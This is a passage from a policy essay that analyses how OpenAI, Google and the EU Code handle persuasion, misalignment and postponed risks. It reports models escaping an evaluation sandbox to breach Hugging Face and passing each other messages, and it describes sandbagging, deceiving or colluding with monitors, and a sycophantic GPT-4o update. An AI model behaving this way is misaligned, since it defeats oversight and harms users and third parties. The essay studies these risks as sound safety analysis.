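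The experts Goldman and Kahn interviewed raised more immediate concerns. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology policy, said OpenAI had ignored context and that persuasion can be extremely dangerous for children, for people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects manipulated media, called the decision a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their models came close to posing them.

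Bogen's concern fits the timing. OpenAI had already rated a model Medium for persuasion, and the next level, High, would have restricted releases. But the same update allowed OpenAI to release High models with adequate safeguards, so the company could have kept the category without withholding every model that reached that level. The sequence is consistent with a conflict of interest, but it doesn't prove that one influenced the decision.

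The best defence of OpenAI in the Fortune article comes from an anonymous safety researcher at another organisation. The researcher thought terms of service were a reasonable way to handle malicious persuasion, which is hard to evaluate before release and more "amorphous and ambivalent" than a weapons attack. Doctors, teachers and charities also have legitimate reasons to persuade people, whereas nobody has a legitimate reason to release a pathogen. Goldman and Kahn point to research from Cornell and MIT, in which Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans talk with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

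A test that measures only persuasiveness would give that chatbot the same alarming score as one spreading the conspiracy theory. Biology raises a similar problem, because the knowledge that helps someone make a weapon also helps others make vaccines. OpenAI still tracks biology, and limits dangerous uses instead of treating all biological skill as harmful. The fact that a capability can be used for good or harm is therefore a stronger reason to choose safeguards carefully than to stop measuring it.

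### What the experiments measured

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published the largest experiment, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, in *Science* in December 2025, eight months after OpenAI's decision. They had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared people a model had tried to persuade with a control group.

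The most persuasive setup moved people by an average of 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by an average of 26.1 points. These points measure movement along a scale, so the first figure doesn't mean that 16% of people changed sides. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

The source of this persuasiveness matters for safety testing. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than a point. Larger models were more persuasive, but training with ten times the computing power added only about 1.6 points. With extra training, a small model that anyone can download became about as persuasive as GPT-4o, a leading commercial model from the previous year.

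A developer that tests only its newest model, before anyone has trained it further, could therefore miss much of the danger. The finding also supports OpenAI's case. If a small group can turn a free model into a skilled persuader, withholding a frontier model prevents less harm than it would in biology, where the most capable models probably help much more than small ones.

The most persuasive models tended to fill their conversations with factual claims, many of them wrong. In the most persuasive setup, about 30% were inaccurate. An election experiment published in Nature the same week also found that models relied on factual claims. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned voters to chat with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. Among 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, a model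 arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The larger effect was about four times that of television-style political advertisements tested in earlier elections.

Effects were larger in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118), where the models shifted opposing voters by about 10 points. Fewer people in the United States were open to changing their minds, perhaps because the race had been in the news for months and both candidates were very familiar.

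These are large effects by the standards of political persuasion, but participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot and were paid for it. Suppose only 2% of voters in a real election between two candidates had such a conversation, and one in ten of them switched from one candidate to the other. Then 0.2% of all voters would switch, and the gap between the candidates would change by 0.4 percentage points. This could decide a very close election but would not change most results.

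In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) compared the model with human persuaders by arranging online debates among 900 people, some of whom unknowingly faced GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the debates that had a clear winner. Without that information, it was about as persuasive as people were. This gain from personal information seems to conflict with the small effect of personal tailoring in the British study, which gives a more reliable estimate because it had far more participants.

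*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) came closer to measuring behaviour. In the study, 1,242 Americans earned money for correct quiz answers while a human or an AI model tried to steer their choices. When the AI argued for wrong answers, it reduced accuracy by 15.1 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for human persuaders, who were paid to succeed. Participants followed the model's advice even when it cost them money, but the sums were small and they had no strong prior beliefs about most of the questions.

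Google DeepMind's researchers have since tried to measure manipulation directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, finance and health. The model used manipulative tactics when told to and changed both beliefs and behaviour, but its success varied by subject and country. How often it used such tactics didn't reliably predict how well they worked. A developer therefore has to recruit human participants rather than just count manipulative sentences in a model's output. Such studies are slower and more expensive than the automated tests OpenAI wanted in 2025.

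None of these experiments measured severe harm, because no ethics committee would approve a study that tried to cause it. They found that one short conversation with an AI can change people's attitudes and, in some cases, minor decisions, but they didn't test the effect of talking to the same model every day for a year. Most of the models tested are also at least a generation old, so the results are better read as a minimum.

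### Persuasion against the five criteria

OpenAI asks for a plausible route from an AI ability to severe harm, and persuasion offers several. Criminals could run millions of personalised scams, which Meta already treats as a possible catastrophe. A hostile government could discourage vaccination during an epidemic, or a model could talk a laboratory employee into giving a stranger access. All these routes depend on people who might refuse or receive a warning in time, but OpenAI sets no minimum probability, so persuasion probably meets this criterion.

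It is harder to say whether persuasion is severe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that health authorities offer a vaccine to 50 million people and an AI campaign leads 1% of them to refuse it. If the disease infects and kills one in 200 unvaccinated people, the 500,000 refusals lead to 2,500 deaths, which meets OpenAI's threshold. But in the British study, only roughly 40% of the effect lasted a month. If 40% of the 500,000 still refuse by the time of their appointment, 1,000 people die, which is below the threshold. The experiments don't show whether people who change their answer on a questionnaire would also refuse a vaccine.

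OpenAI counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage as severe harm, and this restriction matters more for persuasion than for any other risk. An AI campaign that reversed the result of a national election might kill nobody and do little economic damage, in which case it wouldn't count as severe, however large or effective it was. The critics' strongest objection is arguably to this definition, not to how OpenAI applied it to persuasion.

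Whether persuasion is net new depends on who does the persuading. Holding a ten-minute conversation with each of 10 million people takes about 1.7 million hours, or a year of full-time work for more than 800 people. A government or a rich political party could have paid for that in 2021, but a small extremist group couldn't. Since OpenAI's criterion depends partly on who causes an outcome, persuasion by small groups would meet it.

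Persuasion does worst on the measurability criterion, which requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. Researchers can measure attitude change quite precisely, and OpenAI itself tested for persuasion for more than a year, but nobody knows whether 16 points on an agreement scale corresponds to any number of deaths. OpenAI's biology tests are also indirect, since they measure what a model knows and not whether anyone could make a weapon. But biologists can describe the steps from that knowledge to an attack, while the steps from a changed opinion to a disaster are much less certain.

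The evidence is mixed on the last criterion, whether the harm is irremediable. Most persuasion works slowly, and the British study suggests that more than half of its effect fades within a month. People can also use AI to correct false beliefs, as Costello and colleagues did. But a country can't easily rerun an election, and money sent to a scammer abroad often can't be recovered. Mowshowitz fears that a model could persuade people not to fix the damage. That would make the harm irremediable, but it would require a far more persuasive model than anyone has tested.

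On this evidence, OpenAI could reasonably say that persuasion didn't qualify as a Tracked Category in April 2025. Its case for leaving persuasion out of the Research Categories was much weaker, because those exist for possible severe risks that nobody can yet measure well. Experiments since then have strengthened the case for making persuasion a Research Category.

### Whether another policy gives the same protection

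OpenAI moved most of the work on persuasion to other policies, so the removal may matter little if those policies are equally strict. The table compares how OpenAI treats a tracked risk, how it treats persuasion, and how Google treats manipulation.

| | OpenAI, a Tracked Category | OpenAI, persuasion since April 2025 | Google, harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability level that triggers action | High and Critical | None in the framework | One exploratory level |
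| Tests before release | Automated tests for every covered model, with deeper studies if needed | None required by the framework | Early-warning tests before a new frontier model's first full release |
| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Nobody named | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Can it stop a release? | Yes | Not under the framework | Yes |
| Main protection after release | Safeguards that OpenAI has tested in advance | Usage rules and investigations of misuse | Safeguards plus monitoring |

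OpenAI may run persuasion tests that it doesn't publish, and its staff could presumably delay a model that seemed dangerously manipulative. But outsiders have no threshold to hold the company to. For tracked risks, but not for persuasion, OpenAI also promises to publish the scope of its tests and its reasons for releasing a major model.

Google's written policy offers stronger protection, but it leaves the company a lot of discretion. Google has not quantified "severe scale" or listed which high-stakes situations count, so it could find that a highly persuasive model had not reached the threshold. It also takes rivals' models into account, so it could conclude that another persuasive chatbot would add little risk if many others were equally persuasive, which the British results suggest is possible.

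Usage rules work best against deliberate misuse by customers. If a propaganda agency opens a thousand accounts and posts the same story in five languages, OpenAI's investigators can find the pattern and close the accounts. They can also learn things that no test before release would reveal, including who the propagandists are and whether anyone reads their work. OpenAI is right that monitoring is essential for this kind of threat.

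Rules for customers can't stop a model from influencing people badly when no customer has asked it to. For example, on 25 April 2025, ten days after changing its framework, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, to the point of endorsing users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it admitted that the tests it used to decide on releases included none for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because other tests and user feedback looked good.

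Sycophancy is different from political persuasion, and the category OpenAI had dropped might not have caught it. OpenAI noticed the problem and reversed the update within days, which is how monitoring after release is supposed to work. But the update had already reached a very large number of users, and the company concluded that it should have given its testers' concerns more weight. It promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even without clear-cut numbers. OpenAI therefore accepted that some harmful influence needs a check before release, although it had just removed that check for persuasion.

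### How signatories handle manipulation under the EU Code

The final EU Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. In April 2025, European law had looked likely to follow OpenAI instead. Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament were worried about a draft of the Code that made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary.

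OpenAI responded in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which is also the public summary of its framework under the Code. The document defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. All of the examples involve campaigns aimed at the public. The Code also covers attempts to manipulate people who make high-stakes decisions, such as a minister or a general, which OpenAI doesn't mention.

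OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three specified risks, but is "still in the early stages" of developing an approach to manipulation. It gives manipulation a short paragraph instead of a table of tiers. There, it favours monitoring after release and warns that "this risk tier" may change, although it hasn't described a tier.

This is hard to reconcile with the Code, which requires measurable tiers for manipulation and a judgement before release that the risk is acceptable. The unredacted version that goes to the AI Office may contain tiers that the public summary leaves out. If it doesn't, OpenAI appears not to meet the commitments it signed. Its honesty about the gap is still useful, because a company that invented three plausible-sounding tiers would have drawn less criticism without knowing any more about the risk.

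Google, which has also signed the Code, comes closer to meeting it. Its framework has a threshold for manipulation, a test for it and a procedure that can block a release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no entry for manipulation, and the company's response to the Code is in separate legal documents.

Signatories have discussed the problem with the Commission in a joint taskforce. At its third meeting, in March 2026, members considered how to write realistic manipulation scenarios, which developers would then simulate in their tests, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. CADE, a project that follows digital policy for civil society groups, reports that the scenarios could involve chatbots, other applications or AI-generated content that spreads widely. The meeting ended with plans for further work but no agreed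 method, eight months after the Commission published the Code.

The choice of scenario will largely determine which tests developers run. Tests for a chatbot scenario need human participants and conversations, as in the experiments above. Tests for mass-produced content have to account for how posts spread between people, which one-to-one conversations don't reveal. A company that tests only the chatbot scenario could report a low risk while its model remained very useful to a propaganda agency.

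The fourth meeting, on 17 July, was more relevant to OpenAI's preference for monitoring. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office said information about how people use released models could "complement" pre-release tests, which falls short of accepting monitoring as a replacement. The Office also said companies should relax their safety approach in response to a competitor's release only in exceptional circumstances. This would make it harder to excuse a manipulative model by saying that others already exist.

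### What evidence would settle the question

The most useful new evidence would concern behaviour. Researchers could, for example, assign volunteers to use a chatbot for several months, then check public records to see whether they voted, or track whether they kept medical appointments. If large changes of opinion barely changed what people did, OpenAI's decision would look much better. If people acted on what the model told them even when it seriously harmed them, the old Critical level would no longer seem remote.

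It would also help to know how quickly persuasiveness is increasing. The British study found that larger models were modestly more persuasive, but it tested systems from 2025 and earlier. Repeating it with models from late 2026 would show whether the trend had continued. A steep rise would support testing each frontier model before release, while a plateau would suggest that the danger lies mainly in how people train and use existing models.

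OpenAI already has some of the evidence, because its investigators know how many influence operations they have found, how long each one ran before they noticed it and how many people it reached. If OpenAI published those figures for every case, outsiders could judge whether monitoring catches campaigns early enough to replace testing. A single operation that ran undetected for months and reached millions of people would be strong evidence against the claim that another policy covers the risk.

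Experiments can't settle whether changing an election result is a severe harm. Under OpenAI's definition, it is severe only if people die or lose enormous sums of money, while the EU's Code counts damage to democratic processes as serious in itself. The changes OpenAI has described for its planned revision of the Preparedness Framework concern security, monitoring and alignment. It hasn't said whether it will reconsider excluding persuasion, or the definition of severe harm that contributed to that decision.

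## Risks postponed as unmeasurable or judged too remote to test

When OpenAI dropped persuasion, it stopped promising any work on the risk under its framework. It is more cautious about several other risks, which it studies but doesn't measure before every release. Developers give two reasons for holding back tests in this way. They argue that without a sound way to measure a risk, nobody can tell when a model has crossed a threshold, and this exempts every model from tests for that risk. They also argue that testing a model is a waste of time if it has no plausible chance of reaching a threshold, and this can exempt that model from tests for every risk.

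### OpenAI's Research Categories

OpenAI puts an ability in a Research Category if the ability needs more research and threat modelling before anyone can measure it rigorously, or if it causes no severe harm directly but could weaken the safeguards against tracked risks. The table shows the four Research Categories other than nuclear and radiological weapons.

| Research Category | What the model could do | Planned response | When the response applies |
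|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Report on the safeguards against misalignment | When the model is High or Critical for any tracked risk |
| Sandbagging | Perform differently in tests than in real use | Find a way around it, or assume a cautious upper limit on ability | Not stated |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources, to the point of causing severe harm | Make it a Tracked Category | Not stated |
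| Undermining safeguards | Deceive overseers, collude with monitoring models or sabotage safety code | Show that the safeguards hold up against what OpenAI has discovered | When the model is High or Critical for any tracked risk |

The arrangement for long-range autonomy is the best of the four, because OpenAI can act without a test for autonomy. For example, a High rating in biology is enough to require a report on misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. In that report, OpenAI might argue that the model can't complete harmful tasks alone, that it reliably follows instructions, that overseers would catch it, or that it has no access to anything it could damage. A very autonomous model with no High rating would need no report, which makes sense if autonomy is dangerous only when combined with a dangerous skill.

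OpenAI defines autonomous replication narrowly, excluding cases in which the model uses an ability that OpenAI already tracks. A model that hacks into servers to copy itself therefore falls under cybersecurity, while one that rents servers with the proceeds of fraud falls under replication. This avoids counting one danger twice, but the cybersecurity thresholds cover how well a model can attack, not how well it can survive afterwards.

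OpenAI said in 2025 that the threat models for autonomy and replication were "not yet sufficiently mature" for the scrutiny that tracked risks receive. It had tracked both risks since 2023 under Model Autonomy, and in the same passage it mentioned evaluations "applicable to" them, so some tests existed. OpenAI may have had good reason to distrust these tests, but it didn't say what was wrong with them or what a mature threat model would look like.

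Sandbagging matters more than its place on a research list suggests, because it can make the tests for every other risk unreliable. If a model scores 40% on a set of hacking tasks and testers suspect that it held back, OpenAI plans to either draw out its full effort or assume a higher score. Choosing the higher score requires estimating how much the model held back, which nobody can measure well. But overestimating is safer than accepting the 40%.

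The plan for undermined safeguards has a similar weakness. OpenAI promises to make its safeguards robust to any ability or tendency to undermine them that it discovers, but overseers are least likely to discover deception by the models that are best at it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised OpenAI for covering misalignment during internal use, which the framework's previous version had barely addressed, but called the new version "totally inadequate" on misalignment.

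### How Google brought misalignment in

Google postponed a similar risk and made it binding within seven months. In version 3.0 of its framework, published in September 2025, Google described its approach to misalignment as exploratory and "illustrative only". It defined two levels of what it called instrumental reasoning:

- **Level 1:** the model understands its situation well enough, and is good enough at getting around basic oversight, that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.
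- **Level 2:** Google can't detect or rule this out even when it monitors the model's relevant outputs, including its written reasoning.

Google left misalignment off its list of risk domains and recommended no security measures for either level. It left safeguards for level 2 to "future work".

In version 3.1, published in April 2026, Google kept the definition of level 1 almost word for word, but renamed it the Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level and changed what happens once a model reaches it. Google will then periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from high-risk uses inside the company. If it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's reasoning.

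Google's tests may have improved between the two versions, but the threshold needed little work. In April, the company bound itself to wording it had offered only as an illustration in September. This weakens the argument that a developer must finish its research on a risk before it can set a threshold.

The wording also works unusually well when measurement is poor. A model crosses this threshold when Google can't rule the danger out, so a weak test tends to put the model above it. Most thresholds instead require tests to show that a model has a dangerous ability, and a weak test tends to miss it. Google's approach produces more false alarms, but Google limits the burden they create by requiring proportionate measures at this level and reserving its full response for severe risks.

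Google brought only part of the risk into its framework, though. Level 2 has no direct successor in version 3.1. The higher levels in that part of the framework concern a model's ability to speed up or automate AI research, so a model that could evade monitoring but was mediocre at research would not trigger them. Google can also accept the risk from a stealthy model if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have harmful tendencies, which are usually harder to test for than capabilities.

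### Whether uncertainty is a reason to wait

Developers who postpone a risk because nobody can measure it are treating ignorance as a reason to do less. Engineers who don't know how much weight a bridge will carry normally build it stronger. Similarly, a risk that may be severe and is poorly understood seems to deserve a larger safety margin than one that experts understand well.

The objection is stronger for new kinds of danger. OpenAI builds its tests and safeguards around known pathways to severe harm. This works if the harm follows one of those pathways, but a capable model searching for a way to finish a task may find one that its developers never considered.

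Defenders of postponement can reply that a threshold without a valid test is worse than none, because it misleads people. Under Google's rules, a model that reaches none of the defined levels counts as an acceptable risk, so a test that missed a model's dangerous capabilities would formally clear it.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new models have a dangerous ability, and that a test catches 60 of them and wrongly flags 45 (5%) of the harmless ones. Of the 895 models that pass, 40 are dangerous, so the test has cut the share of dangerous models from 10% to 4.5%. If the dangerous models can sandbag and the test catches only 10, then 90 of the 945 that pass are dangerous, or 9.5%. A pass would then be almost no evidence that a model is safe, yet it would look the same in a system card.

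Even so, without any test the company might release all 100 dangerous models, and the weak test at least caught 10. A weak test is worse than none only if a pass leads the company to drop a precaution it would otherwise have taken, such as close monitoring. A developer can avoid this by publishing the result without treating a pass as clearance. OpenAI already accepts part of this reasoning, since it regards the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

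The two sides therefore disagree less about tests than about what should happen until someone has a good one. For long-range autonomy, OpenAI requires a safeguards report in the meantime if a model is rated High in another category. OpenAI would make autonomous replication a Tracked Category at some point, but until then the category itself requires no precaution, and OpenAI hasn't said what finding would prompt the change.

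### Which models OpenAI tests

The remoteness argument appears in OpenAI's rules on which models it has to test. The Preparedness Framework applies to a new or updated deployment only if the deployment could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks OpenAI hasn't already addressed in a Safeguards Report, its record of the protections and how well they work. This includes every frontier model meant for use outside the company, as well as agents (models that take actions with software tools) used only inside it, if they are a substantial advance on earlier ones. It can also include a big change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers train it further. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

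Developers usually apply lighter safety requirements to models derived from earlier ones. A developer can derive a model by distilling a large one (training a smaller model to imitate it), fine-tuning a model (training it further on selected material), or quantizing it (storing its numbers less precisely so that it costs less to run). If the original was below the High threshold, OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for the derived model unless there is reason to believe its abilities have increased significantly.

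This is sensible for quantized models, which are rarely more capable than the original. It is less convincing for fine-tuned ones, because people fine-tune a model to make it better at something, as the researchers did in the British persuasion experiment.

The rule also covers updates and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but developers have to check for such increases to find them. Google uses a simpler check that looks at a new version's origin, size and scores on general benchmarks, and may include short versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. It compares the new version with the last one that had a full assessment, so small gains over several versions can eventually justify retesting.

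In April 2026, Google narrowed its rule for when a model needs another risk assessment. Under version 3.0, meaningful new abilities or a material improvement in performance were enough to require one. Under version 3.1, Google must also believe that the improvement could materially undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. This saves effort on harmless updates, but Google must judge the danger before it does the full assessment.

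Soon after the 2025 framework was released, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected on X that OpenAI had dropped its 2023 requirement to safety-test fine-tuned models and had left this out of its list of changes. Such tests show what a determined attacker could get out of a model by training it for a harmful purpose. In the 2025 version, OpenAI says its testing should match the access attackers are likely to have. It gives the example of testing fine-tuned versions if it plans to release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model.

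OpenAI's position is reasonable as long as the weights stay private, because an outsider can't freely retrain a model without them. If someone steals the weights, the company will have measured the wrong thing. Adler's complaint about the list of changes is harder to answer, because OpenAI could have defended the new rule openly, and readers who use such a list to track a company's commitments need it to include the ones that became weaker.

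OpenAI's rule depends even more on prediction for models still in development. OpenAI applies the framework to a checkpoint, a version saved partway through training, if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. If the forecasts underestimate the model's ability, nobody runs the tests that would reveal the error.

### The Hugging Face incident

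In July 2026 OpenAI found that it had underestimated one of its models. During internal cybersecurity evaluations, several models escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, similar in scale to its public model GPT-5.6 Sol. The models obtained limited private data from Hugging Face but did not affect OpenAI's customer data. Astra, which OpenAI was assessing separately, was not involved.

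OpenAI already had a system for checking a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs of misbehaviour. It used this system on many frontier training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

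OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. But even a weaker monitor would have had plenty to detect, since a model first got unauthorised internet access on 26 May, more than six weeks before the breach.

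The evaluations were risky partly because testers remove many of the protections in customers' versions so they can find out what a model can do. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. So the model was probably much more dangerous in OpenAI's tests than it would have been in a finished product. A company that concentrates its safeguards on release can entirely miss the risks during testing.

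Wider monitoring might not have been enough, because OpenAI's staff missed several warnings they received. One internal team noticed some of the behaviour in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. In early July the models' activity caused an outage. The security team fixed the flaws it knew about, and the evaluations resumed.

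Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July.

Staff at OpenAI could previously let an evaluation continue when they were unsure. For the most severe alerts, they are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Critics of postponement want developers to apply the same principle, that uncertainty is a reason to stop, to whole categories of risk.

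The incident also bears on two Research Categories that OpenAI had kept off its tracked list fifteen months earlier. The models carried out a long cyberattack that no human directed, which resembles long-range autonomy, and they got around the controls placed on them, which resembles undermining safeguards. The incident shows that this behaviour was much less remote than OpenAI's monitoring arrangements assumed. But the damage was far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, so the incident doesn't prove that either category belonged on the list.

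OpenAI had anticipated this danger in the cybersecurity entry of its 2025 framework, where it warned that a model with hacking skills and long-range autonomy might bypass sandboxing and monitoring, and so compromise OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. OpenAI described the pathway well but misjudged which models could follow it and how soon.

A less predictable part of the incident was that models working on separate tasks found ways to leave each other messages and share what they had discovered. OpenAI says this made them far more capable than any one of them would have been alone. Testers who examined one model at a time would have underestimated the group, which supports the objection that developers can't rely on pathways they have already described. OpenAI now monitors every evaluation in which its more capable models use tools, and this doesn't require developers to describe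 the pathways first.

Axios reported that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations. Google's rules might not have covered a similar case, because they exempt further development from the limits on misalignment risk. It isn't clear whether an internal evaluation counts as development or as a "high-risk" internal deployment.

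When OpenAI announced the rewrite of its Preparedness Framework in August, it told reporters that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called the accompanying pause the first time OpenAI had halted any AI development over safety concerns. In September, OpenAI wrote that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. By November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for three stages, beginning with containment during research.

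These changes address which models and uses to cover, but they don't settle what will happen to the four Research Categories. European law already requires OpenAI to assess loss of control, which overlaps with all four, but the company could still leave the categories as research topics in its own framework.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

A developer that skips a test is predicting either that the model will stay below the threshold or that nothing serious will happen before a good test exists. Developers seldom write these predictions down in a form anyone could score, but outsiders can check a few of their expectations and judgements.

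| Date | Expectation or judgement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical | It rated Astra Critical in September 2026, under the old version |
| April 2025 | OpenAI considered the threat model for long-range autonomy too immature for tracking | Its models carried out a long attack without human direction in July 2026 |
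| September 2025 | Google expected its approach to misalignment to change substantially | It adopted a binding level in April 2026 |
| Before July 2026 | OpenAI considered frontier training runs and internal deployments its riskiest workloads | The breach came from evaluations that it wasn't monitoring |
| 27 June 2026 | OpenAI's on-call staff decided that an evaluation didn't need to stop | Models breached Hugging Face two weeks later |

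The five cases in this table are a biased sample, because nobody writes a report when a company skips a test and nothing goes wrong. They make OpenAI look bad, but they can't show how often its decisions are right. It may have made hundreds of correct decisions about models that never came close to a threshold.

A fair record would cover every decision to skip a full assessment, including the uneventful ones. For each, the developer would write down its reason and its estimate of the chance that the model had crossed a threshold. It would also fully test a random sample of the skipped models. If 60 of these tests found no model over the threshold, the developer could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the models it skipped were over it. If it ran only 20 tests and found none, it could say with the same confidence only that the share was below about 14%.

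Random checks would also let the company score its estimates. If staff gave each of 100 skipped models a 1% chance of having crossed a threshold, full tests of all 100 should find about one that had. If the estimates were right, five or more would turn up less than once in 200 times, so finding that many would be good evidence that the company habitually underestimates its models. Random checks work only where a valid test exists, so they can assess the argument that a risk is too remote to test, but not the argument that it can't be measured.

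Postponed risks need a different kind of record, and OpenAI could provide one by publishing, for each Research Category, the date it expects to have a usable test, the finding that would make it start tracking the risk, and any incidents in the meantime that resembled the risk. It has already promised to share summaries of its findings where feasible. OpenAI would struggle to keep describing the delay as preparation if several expected dates passed without a test while similar incidents accumulated. It could fairly say that waiting had been worthwhile if the research produced a test that gave warning of a dangerous ability before any incident did.

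## Whether a safety case can be sound when its author sets the scope

A developer that has excluded or postponed some risks still has to decide whether its model is safe enough to release, and a safety case sets out its reasons. The developer usually writes the case, so it also chooses which risks the argument has to address. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) starts from the assumption that a system is unsafe unless the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, but only for the risks it includes in the case.

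### How exclusions enter the four parts

A safety case has objectives, arguments, evidence and a scope. The objectives define what the developer has to show. In a sample case by Buhl and colleagues, the developer has to show that the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is below 1 in 10 million per year. The arguments are the chain of claims that leads to the conclusion that the objectives are met, and the evidence includes test results and expert reports. The scope describes the system, who can use it and the conditions under which the argument holds.

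A narrow objective can exclude a risk before the argument starts. The sample objective doesn't cover an event that kills 900 people, or any number of separate events that kill ten each. Developers can also narrow an objective later. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). It now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant help but don't meet the new threshold. A safety case based on the old wording might have failed with the same model and test results.

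The usual problem with the arguments in a safety case is that one is missing. A developer could show that its model can't help anyone build a weapon or attack a power grid, and conclude that the model is safe, without considering whether people could lose control of it. The conclusion could then be false even if every claim supporting it were true.

A developer can also rely on an assumption instead of evidence. Google, for example, assumes that nobody else will try much harder than it does to draw out a model's skill at AI research.

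The scope can exclude a risk through a time limit. In the sample case, the developer allows for a year of expected improvements in how people prompt the model and in the software around it, plus some extra training. Once real improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new case. This works while the developer controls the model. If it has published the weights, it can't withdraw the model, and people can keep improving and using it after the case has expired, even if the developer writes a new case.

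Buhl and colleagues require a developer to explain why following its own safety framework keeps the risk acceptable, including why it chose those thresholds. Showing that it followed the framework isn't enough. Under this requirement, if OpenAI wrote a safety case around its three Tracked Categories, it would have to defend leaving out persuasion again.

### A cyber safety case from top to bottom

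*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) outlines what such an argument might look like for cyberattacks. It uses an inability argument, which claims that the model couldn't cause unacceptable harm even without safeguards. OpenAI could not use this argument for Astra, which it has rated Critical for cybersecurity, but the template shows how many claims are needed to get from a test score to the conclusion that a model is safe.

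The top-level claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk of any kind. The developer divides this claim into domains, such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and writes a separate case for each. It then splits the cyber case into conventional attacks, which resemble past ones, and novel attacks.

For conventional attacks, the developer describes risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a person with no security training uses the AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure software. The developer has to show that the AI model can't raise this person to the next skill level, "cybersecurity apprentice".

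Nobody can test that on a real power station, so the developer chooses proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that should predict real ability. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. One set covers finding flaws and another covers exploiting them. To interpret the results, the developer needs to know how beginners and apprentices score without the model.

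Finally, the developer runs the tests. It might let the model work alone, give it occasional hints, or have people solve the tasks with its help. The claim about this risk model holds if the model scores below the apprentice level in every setup and the testers got its best performance.

Each time the developer breaks a claim into smaller ones, it also has to claim that nothing is missing from the breakdown. The table lists these completeness claims and the support that Goemans and colleagues suggest for each.

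| Step | What the developer claims about completeness | Suggested support |
|---|---|---|
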